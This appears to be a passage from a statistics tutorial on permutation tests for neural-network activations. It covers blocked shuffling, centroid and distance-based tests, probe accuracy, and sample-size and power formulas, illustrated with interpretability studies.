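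Liu and colleagues' first statistic was the accuracy of a classifier that computes a centroid for each style from seven sentences, then assigns each recording of the eighth sentence to the nearest centroid. With the real labels, its accuracy was 9.49%. They then shuffled the style labels 1,000 times within each sentence, which gave an average accuracy of 1.25%. No shuffle reached 9.49%, so p = 1/1001.

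The labels need to be shuffled separately for each sentence. Liu and colleagues point out that using the same shuffle for all eight sentences would only rename the classes. If "high pitch" became "whisper" in every sentence, the recordings with the new label would still resemble one another, and the classifier would be just as accurate as before.

The second statistic was the average cosine similarity between recordings of the same style in different sentences. It was 0.285 with the real labels and 0.017 on average after shuffling, again with p = 1/1001. The average covers 1,915 pairs, which aren't independent because many of them share a recording. This doesn't invalidate the test, because every shuffle recomputes the average from the same recordings and so has the same kind of overlap.

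Using sentences as blocks controls only for the sentence. Liu and colleagues note that a recording's duration can also carry information about the style into the activations. Duration is part of the style for "very slow pace", but it may be a confound for "sad emotion", and this test can't separate the effect of duration from that of emotion.

A block also has to be narrow enough. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed words on photographs and gave the pictures to 14 vision models, including several from the DINOv3 family, which learn from images without captions. They rendered almost 300,000 images but averaged each word's results over 96 backgrounds, so the unit was the word. For each of 384 nouns in six categories, such as animals and food, they measured the share of its ten nearest neighbours that belonged to the same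 category. They did the same for 192 brand names in six industries.

Words that look alike can have similar vectors, and words in the same category may look alike, for example because they have similar lengths. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore divided the words into three groups by length and shuffled the category labels within each group 2,000 times. In DINOv3-7B, the largest of the image-only models, 30.8% of a noun's neighbours shared its category, compared with 16.4% expected by chance. None of the shuffles reached 30.8% (p = 0.0005).

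However, an untrained network, which has learned nothing about what words mean, also gave significant results, scoring 18.3% on both nouns (p = 0.039) and brands (p = 0.041). One such result could easily be luck, but two suggest that words in the same category still looked somewhat alike. Word length may contribute, because the words have three to ten letters and each length group covers several lengths. Shared endings could also play a part. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore compare the trained models with the untrained network instead of with chance. DINOv3-7B still stands out, while the older DINOv2 and MAE models, which also learn from images alone, scored only 17.4% to 18.6% on nouns.

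Free and blocked shuffling can lead to opposite conclusions. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared ways to measure how far a model uses the same representations for different languages. Using 21 language models from five families, they correlated each measure with how well the models performed in other languages after fine-tuning (further training) on English. They shuffled the performance scores between models, not between activations, 10,000 times across all models (free shuffling) and 10,000 times within families only (blocked shuffling).

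ANC measures how similarly individual neurons respond to a sentence and its translation. Its correlation with performance was 0.84, with a p-value of 0.0001 under free shuffling but 0.405 when labels were shuffled only within families. ILO measures how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. Its correlation with performance was 0.90, and restricting the shuffling in the same way raised the p-value from 0.0001 to 0.014.

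Models in one family share their architecture, training data and tokenizer. Free shuffling treats the 21 models as independent observations, much like treating the tokens of a prompt as independent. Holmström and colleagues say that the effective number of observations for comparisons between families is closer to five. They conclude that the ANC correlation comes from differences between families, and that ILO is the only measure to pass all their checks.

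### What blocking costs

Blocking reduces the number of possible shuffles. Without it, the 21 scores can be rearranged in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways. Four families have five models each, which leaves 120⁴, or about 207 million, arrangements within families. The fifth family has only one model, SmolLM3, so its score stays in place in every shuffle.

For small datasets, the loss can make a significant result impossible. In the example with eight activations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16 = 0.0625. The same limit applies to five matched pairs, each with one medical and one legal question. There are 32 ways to assign the labels within the pairs, and swapping the labels in every pair gives the same separation as the real labels, so p can't be below 2/32. With six pairs, the minimum is 0.031.

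Blocking also reduces the useful amount of data, because only comparisons within a block count. Suppose half of the 200 questions are long:

| Long questions among the 100 legal | Long questions among the 100 medical | Equivalent number of questions with no confound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 80 | 20 | 128 |
| 95 | 5 | 38 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every legal question is long and every medical question is short. The category never varies within a block, so every shuffle reproduces the real labels and p is always 1, whether or not the classes differ. A regression could still estimate the effect of length and subtract it, but only by assuming how length affects the activations. The data contain no long medical or short legal questions to check that assumption against.

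The choice of statistic can worsen the loss of power. Differences between blocks contribute to both the real statistic and every shuffled one, and can obscure the differences within blocks. Subtracting each block's average before computing the centroids, as Liu and colleagues did with sentences, removes the differences between blocks. Holmström and colleagues used the correlation over all 21 models even when they shuffled within families, though it depends only partly on how the models rank inside each family.

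That may explain much of the high p-value for ANC. Within the four families with five models, ANC's correlations with performance were 0.90, 1.00, 0.70 and −0.70. Averaging these and shuffling within families would give a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.03. Switching to this statistic after seeing the correlations wouldn't be fair, and the negative one is a reason for doubt anyway. Still, a p-value of 0.405 is weak evidence that ANC is unrelated to performance within families.

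### Choosing blocks and planning around them

A researcher can decide which labels to shuffle by asking whether any two inputs could just as easily have had each other's labels if the null hypothesis were true. Tokens of the same medical prompt all get their label from the prompt, so they must be relabeled together. If legal questions tend to be longer than medical ones, the labels of a long legal question and a short medical one are not interchangeable, and the two questions belong in different blocks. Two recordings of the same sentence in different styles can have their labels swapped.

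A block should hold fixed whatever affects the activations and tends to accompany the category, but not the category itself. Suppose a researcher is testing whether a model represents toxicity. Putting texts with slurs and texts without them in separate blocks changes the question to whether the model represents toxicity apart from slurs. That may be worth asking, but a non-significant result wouldn't mean that the model fails to represent toxicity.

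Wide blocks can leave part of the confound in place, as with word length, but narrowing them reduces the number of possible shuffles. An easy check is to run the same test on an untrained network. If that result is also significant, the blocks are probably too wide or omit a relevant variable. The researcher should choose the blocks before seeing any p-values, because trying several sets and reporting the best one produces extra false positives.

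It is better to deal with the confound when collecting the data. In a crossed design, every category appears equally often at every level of the confound, such as 50 short and 50 long questions on each of two topics. Length then shifts both centroids equally, so it cancels in the difference between them, and all 200 questions contribute fully to the comparison. The researcher should still shuffle within blocks. Free shuffling would upset the balance, so length would add variation to the shuffled values but not to the real one, which makes the p-value too large.

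Liu and colleagues planned a crossed design, in which every sentence appears in every style. Gjølbye and colleagues sorted their nouns into four clusters by spelling, with 16 nouns from each category in each cluster. They used the same 96 backgrounds for every word. A study of emotion vignettes, discussed later, controls for topic.

Another option is to write templates that work for both categories, such as "What should I know before talking to a ___?", and fill in "cardiologist" or "barrister". The two prompts form a matched pair, and the shuffle swaps labels within pairs. The effect of the template's wording largely cancels, so the test may detect even a small difference between the topics. The unit is now the template, so 100 pairs from ten templates still count as ten units.

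Crossing controls only for the properties the researcher thought to cross. Gjølbye and colleagues note that their noun categories could still differ in word length or common endings, even with equal numbers in every spelling cluster. "Cardiologist" and "barrister" also differ in length, and probably in how often they appear in the training data.

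## Which class differences a centroid test can see

Suppose the researcher has chosen the right units and blocks, and the permutation test on medical and legal questions gives p = 0.4. The researcher needs to know which kinds of difference the centroid separation can detect before concluding anything about the network.

### Three hypotheses that are easy to confuse

A researcher who asks whether a layer holds information about a category may have any of these null hypotheses in mind:

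- **Equal centroids:** the true averages of the two classes are the same.
- **Equal distributions:** the activation vectors of both classes come from the same distribution, so their averages, scatter and correlations all match.
- **Unpredictable labels:** no classifier can guess the label from the activation vector better than chance.

If the distributions are equal, the centroids are equal and the labels are unpredictable. But equal centroids don't imply equal distributions, because two different distributions can have the same average.

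Two equally common classes have the same distribution exactly when no possible classifier can predict the labels better than chance. The best possible accuracy is ½ + V/2, where V is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two classes' probabilities for any region of the space. V is zero only if the distributions are equal. In practice, though, a researcher trains one kind of probe, which can fail where another kind would succeed.

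Shuffling the class labels tests whether the classes have the same distribution, because the labels are exchangeable under that hypothesis. The statistic determines which differences between the distributions the test is likely to detect. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* that, with some natural statistics, a permutation test is not a valid test of equal means.

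### Two classes with the same centroid

The simplest example is an exclusive-or arrangement, in which the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign:

- Class A: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- Class B: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Suppose class A contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two coordinates is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so the coordinates determine the label. But both centroids are at (0, 0). There are six ways to label two of the four points A. The real labeling and the one that swaps the classes give a centroid separation of 0, and the other four give 2. Every labeling gives a separation at least as large as the real one, so p = 1.

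In a radial arrangement, one class lies nearer the centre than the other:

- Class A: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1)
- Class B: (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3)

A circle of radius 2 separates the classes perfectly. Both centroids are again at (0, 0), so p is again 1.

A linear probe may not help. In both examples, some straight line puts three-quarters of the points on the correct side, but the usual training methods don't find it. Logistic regression, for example, minimizes the average loss. When the two classes are equally common, the slope of the loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the centroids. If the centroids coincide, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), zero weights are the best fit. With unlimited data, logistic regression would therefore give every input a 50% chance of belonging to each class.

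### A network that codes a feature by distance

In 2026, BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set a puzzle containing a trained network with this kind of coding. The network reads short texts and predicts eight features, such as whether the text is a question, mentions food or mentions a country. It is more than 95% accurate on each. The task is to work out how a hidden layer with 64 coordinates represents the features.

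For seven features, linear probes on this layer had an AUC of at least 0.995. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random text with the feature above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For countries, the linear probe's AUC was 0.49, while a small nonlinear probe reached 0.99. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer centroid gave the right answer 49.5% of the time.

The network used the same direction for country and food information. Texts that mentioned food fell on one side of zero along this direction, and other texts on the other side. Texts that mentioned a country lay close to zero, and the rest lay further out on either side. The squared position along this direction predicted country mentions with an AUC of 0.976.

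One solver produced such coding deliberately by penalising a similar network during training whenever a linear probe could read the country feature. The country texts ended up in two clumps with the other texts between them. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.52 on this network, and a nonlinear probe had 0.97. These networks are small and the setting is artificial, so the results show that distance coding is possible, but not how common it is in large language models.

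### Why more data does not help

Suppose the two classes have the same centroid but different covariance matrices, Σ_A and Σ_B, and the researcher has n inputs from each. The difference between the observed centroids then has covariance

(Σ_A + Σ_B) / n.

After shuffling, each new class is a roughly even mixture of A and B, with covariance (Σ_A + Σ_B)/2. The difference between two averages of n such inputs has covariance (Σ_A + Σ_B)/n, the same as before shuffling. The observed and shuffled separations therefore shrink together as n grows, and a test at the 0.05 level rejects about 5% of the time with either 100 or 100,000 inputs per class.

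Wei and colleagues prove that the match is exact for normally distributed classes of equal size. In simulations with 500 dimensions and 50 observations per class, the centroid test rejected about 5% of the time when the means were equal, however much the variances differed.

In real activations, two classes rarely have exactly the same centroid, so with enough inputs a centroid test might detect a tiny shift between classes that differ mainly in their scatter. The result would be significant, but the researcher would have missed most of the difference.

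### When the smaller class scatters more widely

The argument above depends on equal class sizes. With n_A and n_B inputs, the covariance of the centroid difference is

Σ_A/n_A + Σ_B/n_B with the real labels, and

about Σ_A/n_B + Σ_B/n_A after shuffling.

Shuffling the labels in effect swaps the class sizes in the covariance of the difference between centroids. If class A is smaller and more dispersed than class B, its large covariance is divided by its own small size under the real labels, but by class B's larger size under shuffled labels. The observed separation therefore tends to exceed the shuffled ones even when the true separation is zero.

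Suppose one class has 50 questions and the other has 150, and one of the two has four times the variance of the other in every direction. The table gives approximate rates at which a test at the 0.05 level rejects when the centroids are equal.

| More dispersed class | Rejections, one direction | Rejections, ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller one | 15% | 45% |
| The larger one | 0.8% | 0.02% |

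These rejections are correct if the null hypothesis is equal distributions, but they are false positives if the researcher takes them as evidence of a shift.

Anderson and Walsh (2013), in *PERMANOVA, ANOSIM, and the Mantel test in the face of heterogeneous dispersions*, found the same pattern in simulations based on ecological data and artificial distributions. With equal group sizes, differences in dispersion had little effect on PERMANOVA. With unequal sizes, it rejected the null hypothesis too often when the smaller group was more dispersed and too rarely when the larger group was. ANOSIM, a related test based on the ranks of the distances, was generally very sensitive to differences in dispersion.

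The simplest remedy is to collect equal numbers of inputs. If the data have already been collected, the researcher can randomly discard inputs from the larger class. *Exploring the utility of unretouched lithic flakes as markers of cultural change* did this before using PERMANOVA to compare stone flakes from four phases of the Sibhudu archaeological site. With classes of 50 and 150 questions, however, this discards half the data.

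A Welch-type statistic keeps all the data. It is named after the statistician B. L. Welch, who dealt with the one-variable version of the problem in 1947. For two classes whose observed centroids lie a distance D apart, it is

W = D² / (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

where s_A² is the sum of the squared distances from class A's members to their centroid, divided by n_A − 1, and s_B² is the same for class B. The denominator estimates how large D² would be from noise alone. The researcher recomputes it after every shuffle, so W averages about 1 both with shuffled labels and with real labels when the true centroids coincide. Hamidi, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Wd∗-test*, developed a distance-based test on Welch's principle.

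W corrects for the overall amount of scatter but not for its shape. If one class varies mostly in a few directions and the other varies evenly in all of them, the false positive rate can still differ somewhat from the intended level when the class sizes are unequal.

### PERMDISP: a test for scatter

Ecologists often run a companion test called PERMDISP to check whether the classes differ in dispersion. PRIMER-e's *General description*, from the manual of a statistics package for ecologists, describes computing each input's distance to the centroid of its own class, which reduces each activation vector to a single number. An F statistic then compares the classes' average distances. The spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the members of the class, can replace the centroid.

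In the radial example, each point's distance from its class centroid is 1 in class A and 3 in class B, so PERMDISP detects the difference that the centroid test missed. In the exclusive-or example, every point is √2 from its centroid, so PERMDISP misses the difference too.

To get a p-value, PRIMER-e's *p values by permutation* moves all the classes to a common centroid and then shuffles the residuals, the deviations from that centroid. If the centroids differ, shuffling the original activation vectors would put points from two separate clusters in each class, making it look more dispersed.

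According to UW Pressbooks' *Group Comparisons*, if PERMANOVA is significant and PERMDISP is not, the groups differ only in location. If both are significant, the results don't show whether the groups differ in dispersion alone or in location as well.

A non-significant PERMDISP result, however, may only mean that there were too few inputs to detect a difference in dispersion. The ambiguity when both tests are significant is mainly a problem when class sizes are unequal. Anderson and Walsh conclude that, with equal sizes, PERMANOVA identifies differences in location and PERMDISP identifies differences in dispersion. The depression-symptom study described earlier used PERMDISP to decide which layers to trust.

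### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Other statistics can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. The energy distance compares distances between classes with distances within them:

2 × (average distance from A to B) − (average distance within A) − (average distance within B).

In the exclusive-or example, every point in A is 2 units from every point in B. Two independent draws from the same class are the same point half the time and 2√2 units apart otherwise, so their average distance is √2. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 2 − √2 − √2 = 4 − 2√2 ≈ 1.17. Squaring the distances before averaging would give 2 × 4 − 4 − 4 = 0. With squared distances, the formula always equals twice the squared centroid separation, so the energy distance can detect differences that a centroid test misses only because it leaves the distances unsquared.

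Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with a measure of similarity, called a kernel. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2γ²), is 1 when two points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. MMD is the distance between the class centroids after the kernel maps the points into a much larger space, where classes with different distributions have different centroids.

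In thousands of dimensions, both statistics lose much of this advantage. In the idealised space from the background section, with 4,096 independent coordinates, two questions typically lie about 90.5 units apart, and about 95% of pairs lie between 88.5 and 92.5 units apart. Over such a narrow range, distance is almost a linear function of squared distance, so the energy distance behaves much as if it used squared distances. The Gaussian kernel behaves similarly if γ is close to the typical distance, which is a common choice.

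Zhu and Shao (2019) show in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* that, when there are many more dimensions than observations, permutation tests based on energy distance and MMD mainly detect differences in the means and in the total variance. They can detect a difference in total variance because points in the more widely scattered class are typically farther apart than points in the other class.

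They also studied an energy distance based on the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. In high dimensions, this version can detect differences in the distributions of individual coordinates, such as when one class has more extreme values. It has little power to detect an exclusive-or arrangement, where each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both classes.

More data can make other differences detectable again. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Yan and Zhang (2022) let the number of observations N and the number of dimensions p grow together. If N grows more slowly than √p, MMD and energy distance detect only differences in the means and total variance. If N grows faster than √p but more slowly than p^(3/2), they can also detect differences in covariance, such as an exclusive-or arrangement. Differences in higher moments need still more data.

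For 4,096 dimensions, √p is 64 and p^(3/2) is about 262,000. These are rates of growth, so we can't tell from them whether 200 questions are enough to detect a particular covariance difference. The theory also assumes that the variance is spread over many directions. If a layer's activations vary mostly in a few directions, the tests may detect more than the theory suggests.

### DiProPerm: testing along a trained direction

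Instead of comparing distances in the full space, the researcher can look for one direction along which the classes separate. Wei and colleagues call their method direction-projection-permutation, or DiProPerm:

1. Train a linear classifier on the labels and take the direction in which its score changes.
2. Project all the activation vectors onto this direction and compute a statistic, such as the difference between the class means.
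3. Shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier, and repeat the projection and the calculation.

The centroid test is a special case in which the direction is the line between the two centroids and the statistic is the difference between the projected means.

In high dimensions, a classifier can almost always find a direction that separates the classes, even if the labels carry no information. Wei and colleagues drew two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution. Their classifier found a direction that separated the samples well, and it did equally well on shuffled labels.

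They found a similar problem in breast cancer data with 9,674 genes. Two tumour subtypes didn't overlap at all along the trained direction, but the difference between them was not significant. In another comparison, the groups overlapped somewhat, yet the difference was highly significant. A plot of activations along a probe's direction can mislead in the same way.

A trained direction can help when the largest variation has nothing to do with the label. In one of their simulations, each class is a mixture of two clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The first two coordinates of the cluster centres are

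- class A: (3, 30) and (3, −30)
- class B: (−3, 30) and (−3, −30)

and the remaining coordinates are zero. The true centroids are 6 units apart along the first coordinate. With 50 observations per class, noise in that coordinate typically shifts the centroid difference by only 0.2, but noise in the second coordinate shifts it by about 6. A rough calculation gives the centroid test a power of about 19% at the 0.1 significance level that they used. Their trained direction was substantially more powerful because the classifier largely ignored the second coordinate. Here, unlike in the exclusive-or example, more data would also help the centroid test, since the true centroids do differ.

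If the statistic in step 2 divides the difference between the projected means by the scatter along the line between the centroids, as in a t-test, the permutation test is still a valid test of equal distributions but not of equal centroids. Suppose the centroids are equal but class B scatters more widely. Each vector contributes to its own class average, which shifts its projection. In high dimensions, vectors in the same class have similar lengths, so their shifts are nearly equal and their projections stay close together. Shuffling the labels mixes short vectors with long ones in each class, which spreads out the projections. The t-statistic is therefore larger with the real labels, and the test rejects too often, even with equal class sizes.

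### Why probe accuracy often has less power

Studies of neural networks often use a probe's accuracy on held-out inputs as the test statistic. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) compared accuracy with statistics based on class means. The researchers simulated 40 observations with 23 coordinates and shifted one class by the same amount in every coordinate. All the tests kept false positives below 5%, but tests based on means had more power than tests based on the accuracy of linear classifiers.

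A similar gap appeared in brain-imaging data from about 200 people, who each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. A test based on means found 1,232 small brain regions that distinguished the two kinds of sound. The accuracy test found 441, including 399 of those 1,232. Nobody knows which regions truly respond differently, but both tests used the same shuffling scheme and error control, so the test based on means probably found more regions because it has more statistical power.

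Rosenblatt and colleagues give several reasons for the loss:

- Accuracy moves in steps. With 40 independent test inputs, a guesser gets 26 or more right 4.0% of the time, and 25 or more 7.7% of the time. A test at the 0.05 level therefore has to require 26, which uses only 4 of the permitted 5 percentage points.
- Inputs held out for testing don't help to train the classifier.
- Regularisation, which keeps a classifier's weights small, may be too strong, because the best amount for prediction is often more than the best amount for testing.

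Testing the probe on its training data avoids holding out inputs, but in high dimensions this can leave the test with no power, because the probe may reach 100% accuracy with the real labels and with every shuffle of them.

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) compares the accuracy of linear classifiers with the matching tests of means, for normally distributed classes that differ only in their means. When the data are split evenly between training and testing, the accuracy test needs at least √π ≈ 1.77 times as many observations to reach the same power. Rosenblatt and colleagues had put the ratio at 6.3 or more, but they derived it from an early version of this work, so 1.77 is the better figure. The gap narrows when the data have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

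Part of the loss comes from reducing each prediction to right or wrong. A probe that assigns the correct label a probability of 0.51 gets the same credit as one that assigns it 0.99. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the predicted probabilities instead and argue that a test based on them loses no information in large samples. An ideal classifier's odds for one class over the other equal the likelihood ratio times a known constant.

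These comparisons concern shifts in the mean. Kim and colleagues also prove that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by some fixed amount, the power approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. This holds for any classifier in any number of dimensions. A nonlinear probe that learns the exclusive-or pattern will therefore detect it with enough data, but a centroid test will not.

Kim and colleagues describe a test that takes less computation than retraining the probe after every shuffle. The researcher trains the probe once on half the data and shuffles only the labels of the other half. The test is valid because the shuffled labels played no part in training, though Kim and colleagues expect it to have somewhat less power than retraining.

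### Weighting directions by their noise

A defender of probes can reply that a plain centroid separation treats all directions alike, while a probe can give less weight to the noisy ones. Kim and colleagues provide formulas for the size of this effect. Let δ be the difference between the true centroids and Σ the covariance within each class. In high dimensions, the power of a test of means depends on

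‖δ‖² / √tr(Σ²) for the plain centroid separation, and

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ / √d for a separation that divides each direction by its variance.

(The next section explains how these quantities translate into sample sizes.)

Suppose one of 100 directions has a variance of 900 and the others each have a variance of 1. If the centroids differ by 3 units in one of the low-variance directions, weighting helps a great deal, raising the measure from 9/900 = 0.01 to 9/10 = 0.9. If they differ by 3 units in the high-variance direction instead, weighting hurts, lowering the measure from 0.01 to 0.001.

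The simulations by Rosenblatt and colleagues fit this pattern. When the shift lay in a high-variance direction, tests of means designed for high dimensions were far more powerful than accuracy tests. When it lay in a low-variance direction, neither type had a clear advantage, and the best tests of each type used the full covariance without regularisation.

The reply is right about the plain centroid separation, but a test of means can also weight directions. Hotelling's T², a classical test statistic, does so by dividing the centroid separation by the estimated covariance. The factor of 1.77 applies when the classifier and the test of means use the same weighting. A well-weighted probe can therefore be more powerful than a plain centroid test but less powerful than a centroid test with the same weights.

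With 200 questions and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so neither T² nor the corresponding classifier can use the full inverse-covariance weighting. A common compromise is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, but this helps only if the low-variance directions line up with individual coordinates. DiProPerm with a regularised classifier can also find low-variance directions that combine many coordinates.

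### Matching the statistic to the suspected difference

| Suspected difference | Suitable statistic | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| A shift spread over many directions, or along a high-variance one | Centroid separation or pseudo-F | Keep the class sizes equal |
| A shift, with unequal class sizes and unequal scatter | Welch-type statistic | False positives may still be slightly off if the scatter differs in shape |
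| A shift along a low-variance direction | Centroid separation with scaled coordinates, or DiProPerm | Retrain the DiProPerm classifier after every shuffle |
| Wider scatter in one class | PERMDISP | Centre the classes before shuffling |
| A shift, wider scatter or both | Energy distance or MMD | A significant result doesn't show which |
| More extreme values in individual coordinates | Energy distance with absolute coordinate differences | Has little power for differences in correlation alone |
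| An exclusive-or arrangement or other difference in correlation | Difference between covariance matrices, or a nonlinear probe | May need many inputs |
| Distance coding along an unknown direction | Nonlinear probe, scored by its predicted probabilities | The probe has to be able to learn the pattern |
| Whether a particular probe can recover the label | That probe's accuracy on held-out inputs | Less power than a matching test of means if the difference is a shift |

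## How sample size and dimension determine power

For two classes of equal size, a formula gives the number of inputs a permutation test needs to detect a difference between the centroids. That number depends on how far apart the true centroids are and how the activations scatter around them.

### How far apart chance puts two centroids

Suppose each class has n independent inputs, the true centroids differ by the vector δ, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. An average of n activation vectors has covariance Σ/n, so the observed difference between the centroids is δ plus a noise vector e with covariance 2Σ/n. Its squared length is

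D² = |δ|² + 2δ·e + |e|².

The middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to 2 tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ), the trace, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. So

average of D² = |δ|² + 2 tr(Σ)/n.

If the true separation is zero, the centroids typically lie √(2 tr(Σ)/n) apart. With 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 and 50 questions per class, this distance is 12.8 units, as given in the background section.

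This chance distance can be much larger than the true separation without hiding it, because shuffled labels produce nearly the same chance distance. The difficulty is that |e|² varies from sample to sample. For normally distributed activations, its standard deviation is

2√2 · √tr(Σ²) / n.

Here tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions, which are the uncorrelated axes of the scatter. A direction with ten times the variance of another therefore contributes a hundred times as much.

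### The sample-size formula

If |e|² is roughly normal, about 5% of the shuffled values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above their average, which sets the threshold for significance. For 80% power, the true separation has to lift the average of D² a further 0.842 standard deviations above that threshold. So |δ|² must be about 2.49 standard deviations, and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.0 · √tr(Σ²) / |δ|² per class.

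The power for any other n is about

Φ( n|δ|² / (2√2 · √tr(Σ²)) − 1.645 ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The 0.05 level is one-sided because only large distances count as evidence, whichever way the centroids differ.

The formula agrees with a result in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (Chen and Qin, 2010). That result does not directly limit the number of dimensions relative to the number of observations, but it does restrict how unevenly the variance may be spread.

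For 90% power the constant is 8.3 instead of 7.0, and for 80% power at the 0.01 level it is 9.0. If a researcher tests 63 recordings per text, as in the depression study, and divides the significance level by 63, the constant rises to 11.3 and the test needs about 60% more inputs.

Here n is the number of independent units. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends power analysis for language model evaluations and gives an example of dependent data. The DROP benchmark asks several questions about each passage, and accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The questions therefore provided about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions.

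Averaging more responses per prompt reduces only the scatter within prompts. With K responses per prompt, Σ is the between-prompt covariance plus 1/K times the within-prompt covariance. Once the within-prompt term is small, a researcher needs more prompts to increase power further.

### The example with 4,096 dimensions

Suppose all 4,096 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, and the true separation between medical and legal questions is 1, which is one within-class standard deviation. Then √tr(Σ²) = √4,096 = 64, and the formula gives n ≈ 450.

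| Questions per class | Average D² with no true separation | Average D² with a separation of 1 | Standard deviation by chance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 163.8 | 164.8 | 3.6 | 9% |
| 100 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 200 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 450 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 79% |

With 50 questions per class, the test rejects the null hypothesis only slightly more often than it would if the classes were identical, because the separation adds 1 to a quantity that varies by 3.6 by chance alone.

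Halving the separation quadruples the number of questions needed, because the formula divides by the square of the separation. A separation of 0.5 requires about 1,800 questions per class, and a separation of 2 requires about 110.

The power at 450 is 79% rather than 80% because the table includes the variance of the middle term, 2δ·e, which the formula leaves out. This term matters more than |e|² when the separation is strong, and Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) show in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* that power then no longer depends on the number of dimensions. They also believe that Chen and Qin's formula for strong separations contains a mistake, and it does seem to, because it divides by the standard deviation for a weak separation. The mistake hardly affects planning, since in thousands of dimensions the power is close to 100% before the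 separation is strong enough for 2δ·e to matter more than |e|².

### The price of not knowing the direction

If the researcher already knew the direction in which medical and legal questions differ, and which class should score higher along it, an ordinary one-sided test on the projected activations would need only

n ≈ 12.4 · σ² / |δ|² per class,

where σ² is the variance along that direction. In the example that is about 12 questions per class instead of 450. A known direction adds the noise of one coordinate to the comparison, while D² adds the noise of all 4,096. When every direction has the same variance, the centroid test needs about 0.57√d times as many inputs as the test along the known direction, which is a factor of 36 here.

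A better statistic can't avoid this loss of power when the covariance is the same in every direction. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) compares tests of this kind with a theoretical limit on what any test can achieve, and finds that in this case they are optimal for large samples, including constant factors. To do better, a researcher needs information about where the difference lies.

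That information can come from other data, such as an earlier dataset with n₁ questions per class. Suppose the researcher uses the line between that dataset's class centroids as the direction. In the example, the squared length of that line is about 1 + 8,192/n₁, and only the 1 comes from the true separation. With n₁ = 2,000 the squared length is 5.1, so the estimated direction captures 1/√5.1 = 0.44 of the true separation. The new test then needs 12.4/0.44², or about 63 questions per class.

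Splitting a single dataset to find a direction on one part and test it on the other gives less power than running the plain centroid test on all the data. In the example, the best split uses about 320 questions per class to find the direction and 330 to test it, a total of 650 per class, while the centroid test reaches the same power with 450. A separate direction helps when the data for finding it already exist or are much easier to collect, and when the classes differ in the same way in both datasets. If the old medical questions were all multiple-choice, for instance, the direction found from them may mostly reflect format.

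### Effective dimension

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so the number of coordinates is a poor guide to the noise. The effective dimension replaces it:

effective dimension = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

If all d directions have the same variance, it equals d. If one direction has nearly all the variance, it is close to 1. Writing r = |δ|²/tr(Σ) for the squared separation as a share of the total within-class variance, the sample-size formula becomes

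n ≈ 7.0 / (r · √effective dimension).

With r = 0.01 and an effective dimension of 50, this gives about 100 inputs per class.

If r stays the same, a higher effective dimension lowers the number of inputs needed, because spreading the noise over more directions makes its total more predictable. The standard deviation of |e|² is √(2/effective dimension) times its average, which is 20% of the average for an effective dimension of 50 and 2% for 4,096. More dimensions made the problem harder in the example because adding noisy dimensions to a fixed separation raises tr(Σ), so r falls faster than the square root rises.

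If we treat cosine distance as a squared distance, the distance ratio of 1.012 for the hateful and non-hateful tweets corresponds to an r of 0.024 (twice the ratio's excess over 1). With an effective dimension of 50, about 41 tweets per class would be enough to detect a true separation of that size, and the study had 100.

### When a few directions dominate

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream vary far more than the rest. Suppose one of the 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1,000 and the others still have a variance of 1. That coordinate accounts for a fifth of the total variance but over 99% of tr(Σ²), so the effective dimension falls from 4,096 to 26. If the separation of 1 lies along the other coordinates, the formula gives about 7,000 questions per class instead of 450.

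Much milder outliers matter too. A single coordinate with 64 times the variance of the others contributes as much to tr(Σ²) as all the others together.

Dominant directions also make the formula less accurate. Yan and Zhang note that when the dimension is fixed and the sample is large, noise of this kind behaves like a weighted sum of terms z² − 1, where each z is an independent standard normal variable. The sum is close to normal when there are many similar weights, but when one weight dominates, it resembles a single squared normal variable, which is strongly skewed, with mostly small values and occasional large ones.

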